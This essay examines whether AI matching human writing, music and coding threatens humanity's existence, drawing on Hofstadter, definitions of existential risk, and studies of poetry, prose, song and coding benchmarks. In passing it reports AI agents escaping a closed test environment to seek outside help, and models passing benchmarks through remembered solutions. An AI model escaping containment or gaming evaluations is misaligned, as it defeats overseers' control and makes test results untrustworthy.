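# Does human-level AI writing, music and coding amount to an existential threat to humanity?

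## The claim and what "existential threat" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write prose, music and computer programs. Some people hold that once machines do this as well as humans, humanity itself is under threat, even if no machine ever kills anyone. Their claim concerns what happens to people when machines can do things that people had thought only humans could do. It differs from the better-known warning that AI might cause human extinction. Whether the claim is true depends partly on facts about the machines and the economy, and partly on the word "existential", which writers on AI use in more than one sense.

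Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has vividly described the fear behind the claim. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he asked how a self can arise from parts that have no self, and quite a few AI researchers trace their careers to reading it when they were young. He always believed machine minds were possible, but he thought they were very far off.

### What changed Hofstadter's mind

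In a podcast interview released in June 2023, Hofstadter recalled the computers he had known around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a whole program. He came to see AI as the art of making rigid systems behave as if they were fluid, and he expected that nothing would come near the human mind for hundreds of years. Then programs began to reach goals he had thought unreachable. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, other programs beat some of the best Go players, machine translation kept improving, and finally ChatGPT and its successors answered difficult questions and wrote poetry.

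ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI system that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions, write, program and use tools. David Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk that training strengthens a network's connections when it gets an answer right and weakens them when it gets one wrong, billions of times over (*David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*).

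Hofstadter described two possible outcomes. The systems might destroy humanity, which he thought unclear but conceivable. Or humanity might survive as "a very small phenomenon" beside something far more intelligent, which people would understand about as well as cockroaches understand people. He was terrified by the speed of the change, and said a handover spread over hundreds of years might be all right. He would not give a date, saying that part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

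In the second outcome nobody has to die, and it is the one that matters for the claim.

Hofstadter's fear was much older than ChatGPT. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it also had general intelligence, and he later admitted that he had been dead wrong. He could accept this because machines had surpassed people at calculation decades earlier without anyone feeling diminished, and he decided that chess was also more mechanical than people had realised. He found it harder to accept that machines might compose great music. The same book scorns the idea that a cheap, mass-produced "music box" might one day produce pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written. *Sounds Like Bach* describes how he came to doubt that this scorn was justified.

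In the spring of 1995 he found a mazurka in the style of Chopin in a book by David Cope, a composer and professor of music at UC Santa Cruz. Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI) had written it. According to UC Santa Cruz (1996), Cope began work on EMI in the early 1980s, when he had a commission to fulfil. He recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music* that he was putting the commission off and wanted a program that would write something in his own style, so that he could object to it and then compose what he would really have done.

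Hofstadter summarises EMI's method as chopping up a composer's works and reassembling the pieces. Two constraints keep the result coherent. Each voice has to flow from moment to moment much as the voices do in the source pieces, and each fragment has to sit in the sort of place where the composer would have put one like it. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges must fit and the picture must also make sense. He says he would have paid little attention to EMI if he had only read about its design. But he played the mazurka several times on the piano, and it sounded to him nostalgic, a bit Polish, and in no way plagiarised.

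Hofstadter took EMI on a lecture tour and asked his audiences to vote. With short pieces in the manner of Bach, roughly two thirds of a typical audience picked out the real Bach. When he played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, almost everyone who taught composition or theory there mistook EMI's for Chopin's. The Eastman vote shows that people with decades of training sometimes can't tell the difference, but a vote on one pair of pieces is weak evidence of how good a program is in general, and the Bach votes suggest that most listeners could tell. The Eastman result was still enough to upset Hofstadter. In a statement that UC Santa Cruz published before a public symposium with Cope, he said it puzzled him that a program "of such limited focus" could produce musical expression, which he considered deep.

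When computers succeeded at chess, Hofstadter lowered his opinion of the game. If they succeeded at music, he thought he would have to lower his opinion of Chopin, of music as a whole, or of the human mind, and he could not bear any of these. The last, he wrote, would be "the ultimate affront to human dignity". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of his, heard him tell some twenty Google engineers in May 2014 that he was terrified. She concluded that he feared intelligence and creativity would prove too easy to produce, not that machines might be malicious or too clever.

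That fear is different from the fear of eclipse. If the mind is shallower than Hofstadter believed, it was already shallower before EMI, whereas the eclipse he described in 2023 would change people's situation. A discovery about minds can cause grief, and the grief may have consequences, but it is hard to see how the discovery alone could be a catastrophe.

When the science writer John Horgan (2025) asked in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* whether AI still scared him, Hofstadter said yes, and compared humanity to a driver who hits thick fog and pushes harder on the accelerator. He said people might end up "like cockroaches or amoebas", having designed their own evolutionary successors. He also mentioned an essay from about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether machine descendants would count as "us" the way great-great-grandchildren do. A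 few years later he changed the date in the title to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering about 2033.

Hofstadter's view of the systems themselves is more mixed. The blogger kwnorton, in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, quotes a short paper of May 2026 in which Hofstadter grants that language models mean something by their words, though only to a limited degree so far. He also dwells on their blunders, such as a proposal to balance a full glass of water on a marshmallow, and admits that the doubt these raise is "a huge relief to me". He does not welcome the messages he gets from dozens of readers about signs of awareness in their chatbots. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, reprints one of Hofstadter's replies and describes it as compassionate but skeptical.

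### Two senses of "existential"

In the year of Hofstadter's podcast interview, Nir Eisikovits, of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, argued in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* that the danger of AI is existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". Humanity will survive, he says, but with a poorer way of existing. He argues that people who let AI decide whom to hire or who should get a loan will gradually lose the capacity to decide, through lack of practice. Recommendation engines remove the chance encounters that lead people to places and other people they come to value. And if ChatGPT ends the writing assignment, teachers lose one of their main tools for teaching students to think.

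He dismissed the apocalypse because AI could not plan the intermediate goals that a disaster would require, and because it had no independent access to enough critical infrastructure. At least the first reason now looks weak. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, discussed in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, AI agents escaped a closed test environment and coordinated to search the internet for help with their test problems. But Eisikovits's positive argument does not depend on either premise, because people can lose the habit of judgement whether or not the machines are dangerous.

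Jerry Kaplan, the AI entrepreneur in that 2026 interview, is unmoved by the incident and puts the danger on a par with an alien landing. He uses "existential" in its narrowest sense: "Existential risk means wiping out humanity."

"Existential" can describe a threat to existence, as in Kaplan's use, or a threat to what makes a human life worth living, which is nearer to what people mean by an "existential crisis". Kaplan and Eisikovits could agree on every fact about a future in which nobody dies and hardly anyone can write an essay, yet Eisikovits would call AI an existential threat and Kaplan would not. Some of the disagreement over creative machines is probably about the meaning of the word in this way. Readers may also see evidence for a threat in the milder sense and react with alarm that only the graver sense would justify.

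The matter would be simple if the technical literature on existential risk sided with Kaplan. It doesn't, quite.

### The strict definition

Most later writers start from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy* in 2013. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either an early end to all intelligent life that began on Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of "its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes extinction because an extinct species has no potential left. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent. In plainer words, an existential risk is a risk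 of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and an existential catastrophe is that event or outcome itself.

Bostrom sorts these outcomes into four classes based on how they relate to technological maturity, his term for a state in which civilisation has come close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity, for instance because an engineered virus kills everyone.
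- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity lives on but never gets there, for instance because a stable world government blocks all further technical change.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismally bad and beyond repair. Bostrom's example is a world where machine intelligence has replaced people and is rich and capable, but has no conscious experience, so that nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.
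- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity in good order and something ruins it later, such as a hostile encounter with extraterrestrials.

The claim about creative machines is most plausible as a case of flawed realisation. By "dismally" Bostrom means that the world achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. One of his examples is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks "some other crucial ingredient" of a valuable future. He doesn't say what the ingredient might be. Someone who believes that it includes the exercise of human skill, or human authorship of the culture, could correctly call a safe and comfortable world of machine-made art a flawed realisation.

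No experiment can settle whether they would be right. Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation are descriptive categories, while the other two depend on a value judgement.

Greaves goes further and shows that even the badness of extinction depends on what one considers valuable. If the goodness of a world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, early extinction is enormously bad because it removes almost all of that total. If an outcome is bad only when it is bad for somebody, it is harder to explain why it matters that future people never come to exist. And if relieving suffering has very strong priority over promoting happiness, it is less clear that extinction would be bad at all.

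The same goes for who counts as "humanity". Both Bostrom and Ord use the word as shorthand for intelligent life that began on Earth, and Greaves adds that such life should be sentient. She accepts that, from an impartial point of view, AI could replace *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species without catastrophe if it shares the properties that made humans special. Hofstadter raises the same issue when he asks "Who will be we?" On this reading, the eclipse he dreads is not an existential catastrophe if the successors are conscious, flourish, and count as heirs, but it very likely is one if they are not conscious. Someone whose loyalty is to human beings in particular will reject this broad reading, and the definition can't show that they are wrong.

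We must also choose how to measure the loss of potential. One option is to define "potential" as the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this definition with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and has the technology to last until humanity dies out, except for a chance of about 1% that someone overthrows it. Because the best future is still possible, the definition implies that humanity has lost no potential and that there has been no existential catastrophe, which Greaves finds hard to accept.

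Her alternative measures the loss in expected value, which means the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, and then added up. Leaving aside refinements about how to read the probabilities, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given *C*] > α × (E[V] − E[V given *X*])

where V is the value of the future, *X* is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction. Greaves says 90% would do for α and 50% would also be reasonable. To see how it works with invented numbers, let a free future be worth 100, a future under the dictators 5, and extinction 0, and suppose that before the takeover everyone could count on a free future. Afterwards the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95. The takeover has cost about 94 of the original 100, which is above even the stricter threshold. So the two measures disagree completely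 about one and the same event. Greaves concludes that "potential", once one understands it properly, has to mean expected value anyway.

Someone who argues that people will permanently lose their place to creative machines therefore doesn't have to prove that recovery is impossible. They do have to show that recovery is very unlikely and that the world without it is worth far less, and both are hard to show.

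### Three tests, and the claim in steps

These definitions yield three tests for any proposed harm. It must affect all of humanity, including future generations (scope), cause extinction or a drastic loss of potential (severity), and allow no recovery (permanence).

Bostrom classifies risks by scope, severity and probability, and includes permanence in his worst grade of severity. Permanence deserves a separate test because it is easy to take for granted. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic were among the worst events in history, yet Bostrom notes that they hardly register on a graph of world population. Derek Parfit, whom he quotes, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater,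 because survivors could carry on a civilisation that has so far lived through only a tiny fraction of its possible history.

Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, but after 2200 everything returns to normal. The loss of expected value may be as large as that from extinction, even though the world recovers. She suggests adding permanence as a condition to exclude such cases, because the ones that really worry people all involve a permanent loss. A loss can be permanent without anybody noticing that it is. In another of her cases, a dictatorship is secretly unbreakable, and its subjects reasonably go on hoping for a liberation that will never come.

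The losses that Eisikovits describes are existential in his own sense of the word, but probably not in Bostrom's. They could spread to most of the world, but the impoverished life he expects sounds milder than the loss of most of what the future could hold. A generation that has lost a skill through disuse can also usually learn it again while teachers or books remain. The losses would still be a serious harm if they happened.

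The claim itself comes to three steps:

1. AI systems reach human level at writing, composing and programming.
2. Because they do, people lose something that matters.
3. The loss passes all three tests: it reaches all of humanity, it is drastic, and humanity never recovers from it.

Step 1 is vague until it specifies which people the machine is compared with and who judges. "Human level" means performing as well as people on a stated task. EMI reached it when the Eastman faculty compared its music with Chopin's, but fell short when most other audiences compared its music with Bach's. Step 2 depends on the word "because", since a loss that would have happened anyway, or that comes from a quite different ability of the machines, doesn't support the claim. Step 3 is the most demanding, and it is the step that people already upset about step 2 are most likely to skip.

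AI that matches human skill could lead to four kinds of harm that might count as an existential threat. Loss of purpose, the subject of an essay by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, is the harm of living in a world where nothing you do is needed, even if you are safe and well off. Loss of work and income begins when machines take over paid tasks, and it becomes a wider danger if the people who did those tasks find no other way to earn a living or keep a share of what the machines produce. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace human participation, without any planned takeover. It overlaps with what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative existential risk. Takeover and misuse are the violent kind, in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes or people use them for mass destruction.

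## Writing and music: what blind comparisons with people show

Researchers can check a computer program by running tests, and a chess move by whether it helps to win the game, but they have no such check for poems. To find out whether a machine writes poems at human level, they have to ask people, and the result depends a good deal on what they ask.

In a detection test, judges try to tell the machine's work from a person's. When half the works are machine-made, judges who guess will be right about half the time. Hofstadter's lecture votes on Bach and Chopin were informal detection tests. In a preference test, judges say which work they like better or rate each one. An expert rating does the same with judges trained in the craft. Most of these tests are blind comparisons, so the judges don't know whether a person or a machine made each work.

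These tests measure different things, so a system can pass one and fail another. People may enjoy a work that is obviously machine-made, or be bored by one they can't distinguish from human work.

### ChatGPT against ten poets

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested whether people could tell AI poems from human ones in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), which newspapers reported widely. They collected five poems each by ten English-language poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the living poet Dorothea Lasky, leaving out the most popular poems. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five, without selecting for quality. Each of 1,634 people read five poems by one poet and five imitations, and judged whether a person or AI had written each one.

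Participants correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or a machine 46.6% of the time. Over 16,340 answers, that is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be bad luck, so they shared a wrong idea of what machine poetry is like. They took the imitations for human work more often than the real poems.

In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm, imagery and beauty. ChatGPT's poems scored higher on every quality except originality, where the difference was not statistically significant. Their overall quality was rated about one point higher on a seven-point scale. Porter and Machery think people preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand. In the detection test, readers had complained that a human poem "doesn't make sense" 144 times, against 29 times for ChatGPT's. Porter and Machery suggest that readers expected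 to prefer the human poems, and so assumed that the simpler poems they liked were human. About 90% of those in the detection test read poetry a few times a year or less.

Ernest Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, replied in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that the two sets of poems are easy to separate. His rule is to call a poem machine-made if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule is right for about 88% of the poems in each set. So anybody who knew what to look for would have detected the imitations that casual readers missed. Davis thinks the participants would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind.

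Davis also disputes the quality of the imitations. In the fifty poems he finds hardly a thought, metaphor or phrase of any interest, and one merely quotes the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. He thinks that none of the ten poets, except possibly Chaucer, wrote for mass appeal, and that Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker might have had a warmer reception. That is a guess, but it points to a real weakness, since people who rarely read poetry may prefer ChatGPT to T. S. Eliot mostly because Eliot doesn't appeal to them.

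Other detection studies also find that readers often miss signs of AI authorship that are present in a text. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* reports this for Japanese texts from seven language models. It also cites an older experiment with stories, news articles and recipes, in which readers' accuracy fell from 58% with GPT-2 to 50% with GPT-3. But *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* warns that such studies differ in almost everything, including genre, judges, language and model, so one can only guess why their results vary.

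### Trained writers against fine-tuned models

Porter and Machery tested ChatGPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and nearly all their judges were amateurs. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave the same texts to trained and untrained readers, so we can see how much the results depend on the judge.

Researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each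 author's complete books.

The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Each saw one human and one machine excerpt and chose the better written. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the author's style. The results are odds ratios, which are above 1 when the judges favoured the machine and below 1 when they favoured the human writer.

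| Judges and question | Models with a prompt only | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| MFA-trained readers, closeness of style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| General readers, closeness of style | 1.06 (no significant preference) | 16.65 |

Trained readers preferred the humans' writing by a wide margin when the models had only a prompt, but general readers already thought the models wrote better. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' writing.

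The odds ratios make the differences look bigger than they are. Each is the odds of choosing the machine's text divided by the odds of choosing the human's, which with only two options is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 1.87 corresponds to choosing the machine 58% of the time, because 0.58/0.42 is 1.38, and 1.38 squared is about 1.9. The general readers' 5.42 corresponds to 70%. The 95% confidence interval for the trained readers' result converts to about 52% to 63%. The trained readers were therefore close to evenly split on quality, but they had a much stronger preference on style, choosing the machine 74% of the time.

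Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing the features that make AI prose recognisable. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained readers tended to reject the excerpts that Pangram scored as most machine-like, partly because these were full of clichés, while general readers were hardly bothered by them.

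The machines matched gifted people near the start of their careers, who were paid $75 an excerpt to imitate someone else's voice, rather than Rushdie or Atwood themselves. Neither the people nor the machines had to invent what happens, because the outline came from a real passage by the author being imitated. The fine-tuned models' results rest on 4,320 judgements but only 30 machine excerpts, one for each author. However, all the models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

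*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a companion study with 28 expert and 131 lay judges. The experts chose the human text in 82.7% of cases when the models had only a prompt, but chose the machine text in 62% after the models were fine-tuned. Lay judges preferred the machine text both with and without fine-tuning. They mostly mentioned flow and clarity, often calling a text "easier to follow", while experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. Afterwards, many experts said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from a person's.

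### Longer texts, prizes and publishers

On 9 March 2026, the New York Times journalists Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson published a quiz called "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?" More than 86,000 readers took it, and 54% preferred the AI text. The political scientist John Tures discusses the quiz in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, and Chakrabarty and colleagues cite its result in support of their own.

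So many people took the quiz that the percentage is very precise, but only for the few passages it used. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that an AI system had picked the human samples, and that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData (2026), a website about data and statistics, points out that the passages were short and did not have to stay coherent for long, and guesses that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now.

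Research on translation offers some support for this. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers compared professional and AI translations into English of 8,000-word excerpts (about 30 book pages each) from Japanese, Polish and French books. They preferred the professional translations, though they often found the AI versions readable and sometimes liked them better. Like the poetry readers, they struggled to tell which version was the AI's, but they liked its work less rather than more. Their preference therefore wasn't simply due to knowing that a person had written the other version. However, 15 readers is a very small sample, and translation doesn't require inventing a plot.

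Models show familiar weaknesses when they have to invent a story themselves. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling assistant, summarises earlier complaints from writers about repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, moralising endings. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short excerpts partly because they thought a model could not yet sustain quality, theme and plot together over thousands of words by itself, though they believed it was only a matter of time before one could.

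A literary prize may have been an accidental blind test of longer writing, but the result is unknown. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize accepts unpublished stories of 2,000 to 5,000 words. Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* (2026) reports that "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean category in 2026, and that readers then alleged it might be the work of AI. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Nazir insists he wrote it and that the foundation behind the prize stands by him. Sigrid Rausing of the magazine *Granta* said that the judges might have rewarded AI plagiarism and that "perhaps we never will know". *Granta* had put the story to the chatbot Claude, which replied that a human had almost certainly not produced it unaided, but that reply is also a guess and can't settle who wrote the story.

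The accusation is unresolved. Either machine prose beat human entries before expert judges, at several times the length of the excerpts in the MFA studies, or readers mistook a man's own writing for a machine's. Until we know which, the case shows only, perhaps, how hard it has become to establish authorship from a text alone. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) mentions that the horror novel *Shy Girl* was cancelled over suspected AI use. That cancellation also tells us little about how good the book was or who wrote it.

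### Songs

The most quoted figure on AI music comes from a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, which Ipsos conducted for the streaming company Deezer (2025). Respondents heard three tracks, two by AI and one by people. Deezer reports that 97% failed when asked to say which were fully AI-generated.

The 97% is the share of respondents who failed, presumably by getting any of the three tracks wrong, and not the share of songs people misjudged. Someone who tosses a coin for each track gets all three right one time in eight, so 87.5% of coin-tossers would fail. The respondents did worse than that, as the poetry readers had, but a single misleading track could be the reason. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three tracks were rock, and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band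 Juicy Lucy. Nine thousand listeners are plenty, but three tracks are far too few to represent all machine-made music, and the age of the human recording may have misled people.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more careful test at a Brazilian university. The AI songs came from Suno, a service that turns text prompts into songs, and Suno's users had already posted them online. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of independent artists' work, made before Suno existed. The researchers excluded anyone who missed an attention check or already knew one of the songs, which left 308 listeners. Each judged four pairs of songs, for a total of 1,232 answers. Listeners could say that the first song was AI, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't tell. They named a single song as AI in 57% of answers, and 60% of those picks were right.

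How far is 60% from guessing? The number of picks, *n*, is 57% of 1,232, or about 702. If every pick were a guess, the share of right answers would vary around 50% with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) = √(0.25 / 702) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. In 95% of such experiments the result would land within 1.96 standard errors of 50%, a margin of 3.7 points either way. The listeners were 10 points above 50%, so they did hear something.

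Listeners could tell Suno songs from human songs only when the two sounded alike. Each listener heard two random pairs and two pairs that matched a Suno song with a similar-sounding human song. They were right 53% of the time on random pairs, 66% on similar pairs, and 75% on similar pairs with lyrics. If the picks were divided evenly between random and similar pairs, there were about 350 of each, which gives a margin of error of 5.2 points. The 66% is therefore clearly better than guessing, but the 53% is not.

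When pairs are random, a true success rate of 57% or 58% would also fit the data, so the researchers go a little too far in concluding that listeners cannot tell the songs apart. It would take about 1,070 picks for a result of 53% to clear the margin of error. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats every pick as independent, although each listener made several and the random pairs used only five Suno songs. The 60% figure, on the other hand, leaves out everyone who didn't settle on one song. Across all 1,232 answers, listeners identified the machine's song only about 34% of the time.

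Pairs of similar songs were easier, probably because listeners could focus on the singing and production instead of the genre. Listeners with more than ten years of practice on an instrument did better, as did those who already knew about AI music.

The same calculation weakens a bolder claim, that even experts can't distinguish machine-written music from Beethoven's. In *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026), 20 highly trained musicians compared a piece by Beethoven with a machine's imitation. Nine correctly identified the human piece, nine chose the machine's, and two were unsure. The paper presents this even split as strong evidence for the claim, but with 18 definite answers the margin of error is 23 percentage points, so the result is consistent with any true success rate from 27% to 73%.

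Other tests ask listeners which song is better or more convincing. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners heard pairs of songs and chose the more realistic one. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and songs from several AI systems rated higher than those by human composers. The ratings also depended heavily on which songs were selected. Songs from Udio, a rival of Suno, scored 1,093 in the researchers' own collection but 887 in another dataset. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means the higher-rated songs would be expected to win about 77% of the time. Figueiredo and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which participants generally preferred AI songs to songs by independent artists.

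### Ease, quality and the market

General readers and listeners often prefer the machine's work, but their preference may be weak evidence of its quality. Davis thinks that people chose the poems that were cheery and shallow, and that this may be perfectly reasonable without making the poems good. The reasons that lay judges gave Chakrabarty and Dhillon fit his view. So do the results of the larger study, where general readers leaned towards the machine as a group but hardly agreed about which excerpts were better. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on writing quality before fine-tuning and 0.12 after it, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for trained readers.

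Blind judgements of poetry were erratic long before machines wrote poems. Davis recalls an experiment, published by the critic I. A. Richards in 1929, in which students read poems without the authors' names. Some praised what George Orwell later called spurious bombast, and the students responded coldly to a great sonnet by John Donne. This is a reason to give less weight to lay readers' judgements in favour of ChatGPT. It should also make us a little less sure of our own taste when we know which poem is by Whitman.

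The objection doesn't explain every result, because trained readers who talked about voice and imagery rather than ease also came to favour the fine-tuned models, though only narrowly on quality.

The counterargument is that people buy writing that is easy to read. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that general readers resemble the book-buying public more closely than MFA graduates do. They quote a judge in a copyright case against Meta, who wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution", meaning that a person who buys an AI romance novel instead of a human's has replaced one with the other, whatever critics think. There are signs of demand for AI fiction and music. *AI Fiction in the Wild* found that more than a third of the chatbot conversations it examined contained fiction, including original stories, fan fiction and erotica. The Jerusalem Post reported that The Velvet Sundown,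 an AI band, had reached around a million monthly listeners on Spotify before people learned it was AI.

But customers don't usually choose blind. They may see a label, and people tend to rate work lower when they believe a machine made it. In Deezer's survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-generated track. Such tracks made up about a third of daily uploads to the platform at the time, but only about 0.5% of streams. Up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so their low share of streams partly reflects its own policy. Blind preference therefore shows what could sell where people don't know or don't care who made a work, but it is a poor guide to what they will choose when they know and care.

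The right measure depends on the harm in question. Machine-made songs need only satisfy casual listeners to threaten a songwriter's income. Hofstadter feared a machine that could match Chopin, and one that pleases people who rarely listen to Chopin, or equals a promising student, has not yet done that.

### What machines have matched so far

There is good evidence that AI can write short literary prose in a known author's style at a human level. Both trained and general readers rated fine-tuned models' passages of up to 450 words as equal to or better than those of MFA-trained writers, and general readers did so even when the models weren't fine-tuned. Casual readers liked ChatGPT's short poems more than those of famous poets, but Davis's criticisms don't support the conclusion that it wrote as well as they did. Ordinary listeners find AI-generated popular songs at or near the level of independent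 artists' songs, though they may still notice the difference when they hear two similar songs in a row.

These comparisons provide much less evidence about long or outstanding work. None compares a machine's novel with a novelist's, and the professional translator won the one that ran to 30 pages. None compares machine songs with those of the leading songwriters, and the test against Beethoven was too small to show much. Most of the writing tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may already be better than the tests show.

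## Coding: from short tests to whole projects

Programmers test a program with small pieces of code that run it on chosen inputs and check the results. A computer can run these tests thousands of times without anyone reading the program, so measuring coding skill doesn't depend on whether the judges are casual or trained.

Automatic checks also help to train the models. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model when it succeeds, for example when its code passes a test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this method, which it says is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. So we should expect machines to be further along in coding than in most other work, and be careful about assuming that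 progress in coding carries over to other work.

The weakness of a test is that it checks only what its writer thought of checking.

### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

*SWE-bench* (2023) is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models. Its problems come from the website GitHub, where users of open-source programs file "issues" that describe a bug or a missing feature, and programmers respond by changing the code. *SWE-bench* contains 2,294 issues that programmers had already resolved, from 12 popular Python projects. A model receives the text of an issue and the whole code base as it stood before the repair, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

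The model doesn't see the tests. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others passed before and must still pass, to check that the repair breaks nothing else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a model gets credit for a problem only if every test passes.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench problems. Some problems were unfair, so in August 2024 OpenAI released a cleaner set, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500. By early 2026 the best score on these was 80.9%, but it had risen only six percentage points in six months, and it wasn't clear whether the models or the problems were limiting progress.

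OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one problem, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the issue, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. Another problem came from a change that resolved three separate issues, and the tests covered all three although the description given to the model covered only one.

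About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. If nobody could pass those, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model at 80.9% could gain only about 3 more points. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them suggests that it used remembered details of the project. The tests required a parameter that the issue never asked for. The reasoning noted that the project had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1, and that the hidden tests would probably check for it.

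Models can recall details of the benchmark's problems and solutions because they train on public code, which includes the projects in the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the problems, and each reproduced details of some solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. When given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the fix.

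In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that the research institute Epoch AI now labels "Flawed" (*SWE-bench Verified*). OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes the new test as harder and more varied, with code that models had not yet seen.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which AI agents (models that run programs and edit files by themselves) and a human supervisor found 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

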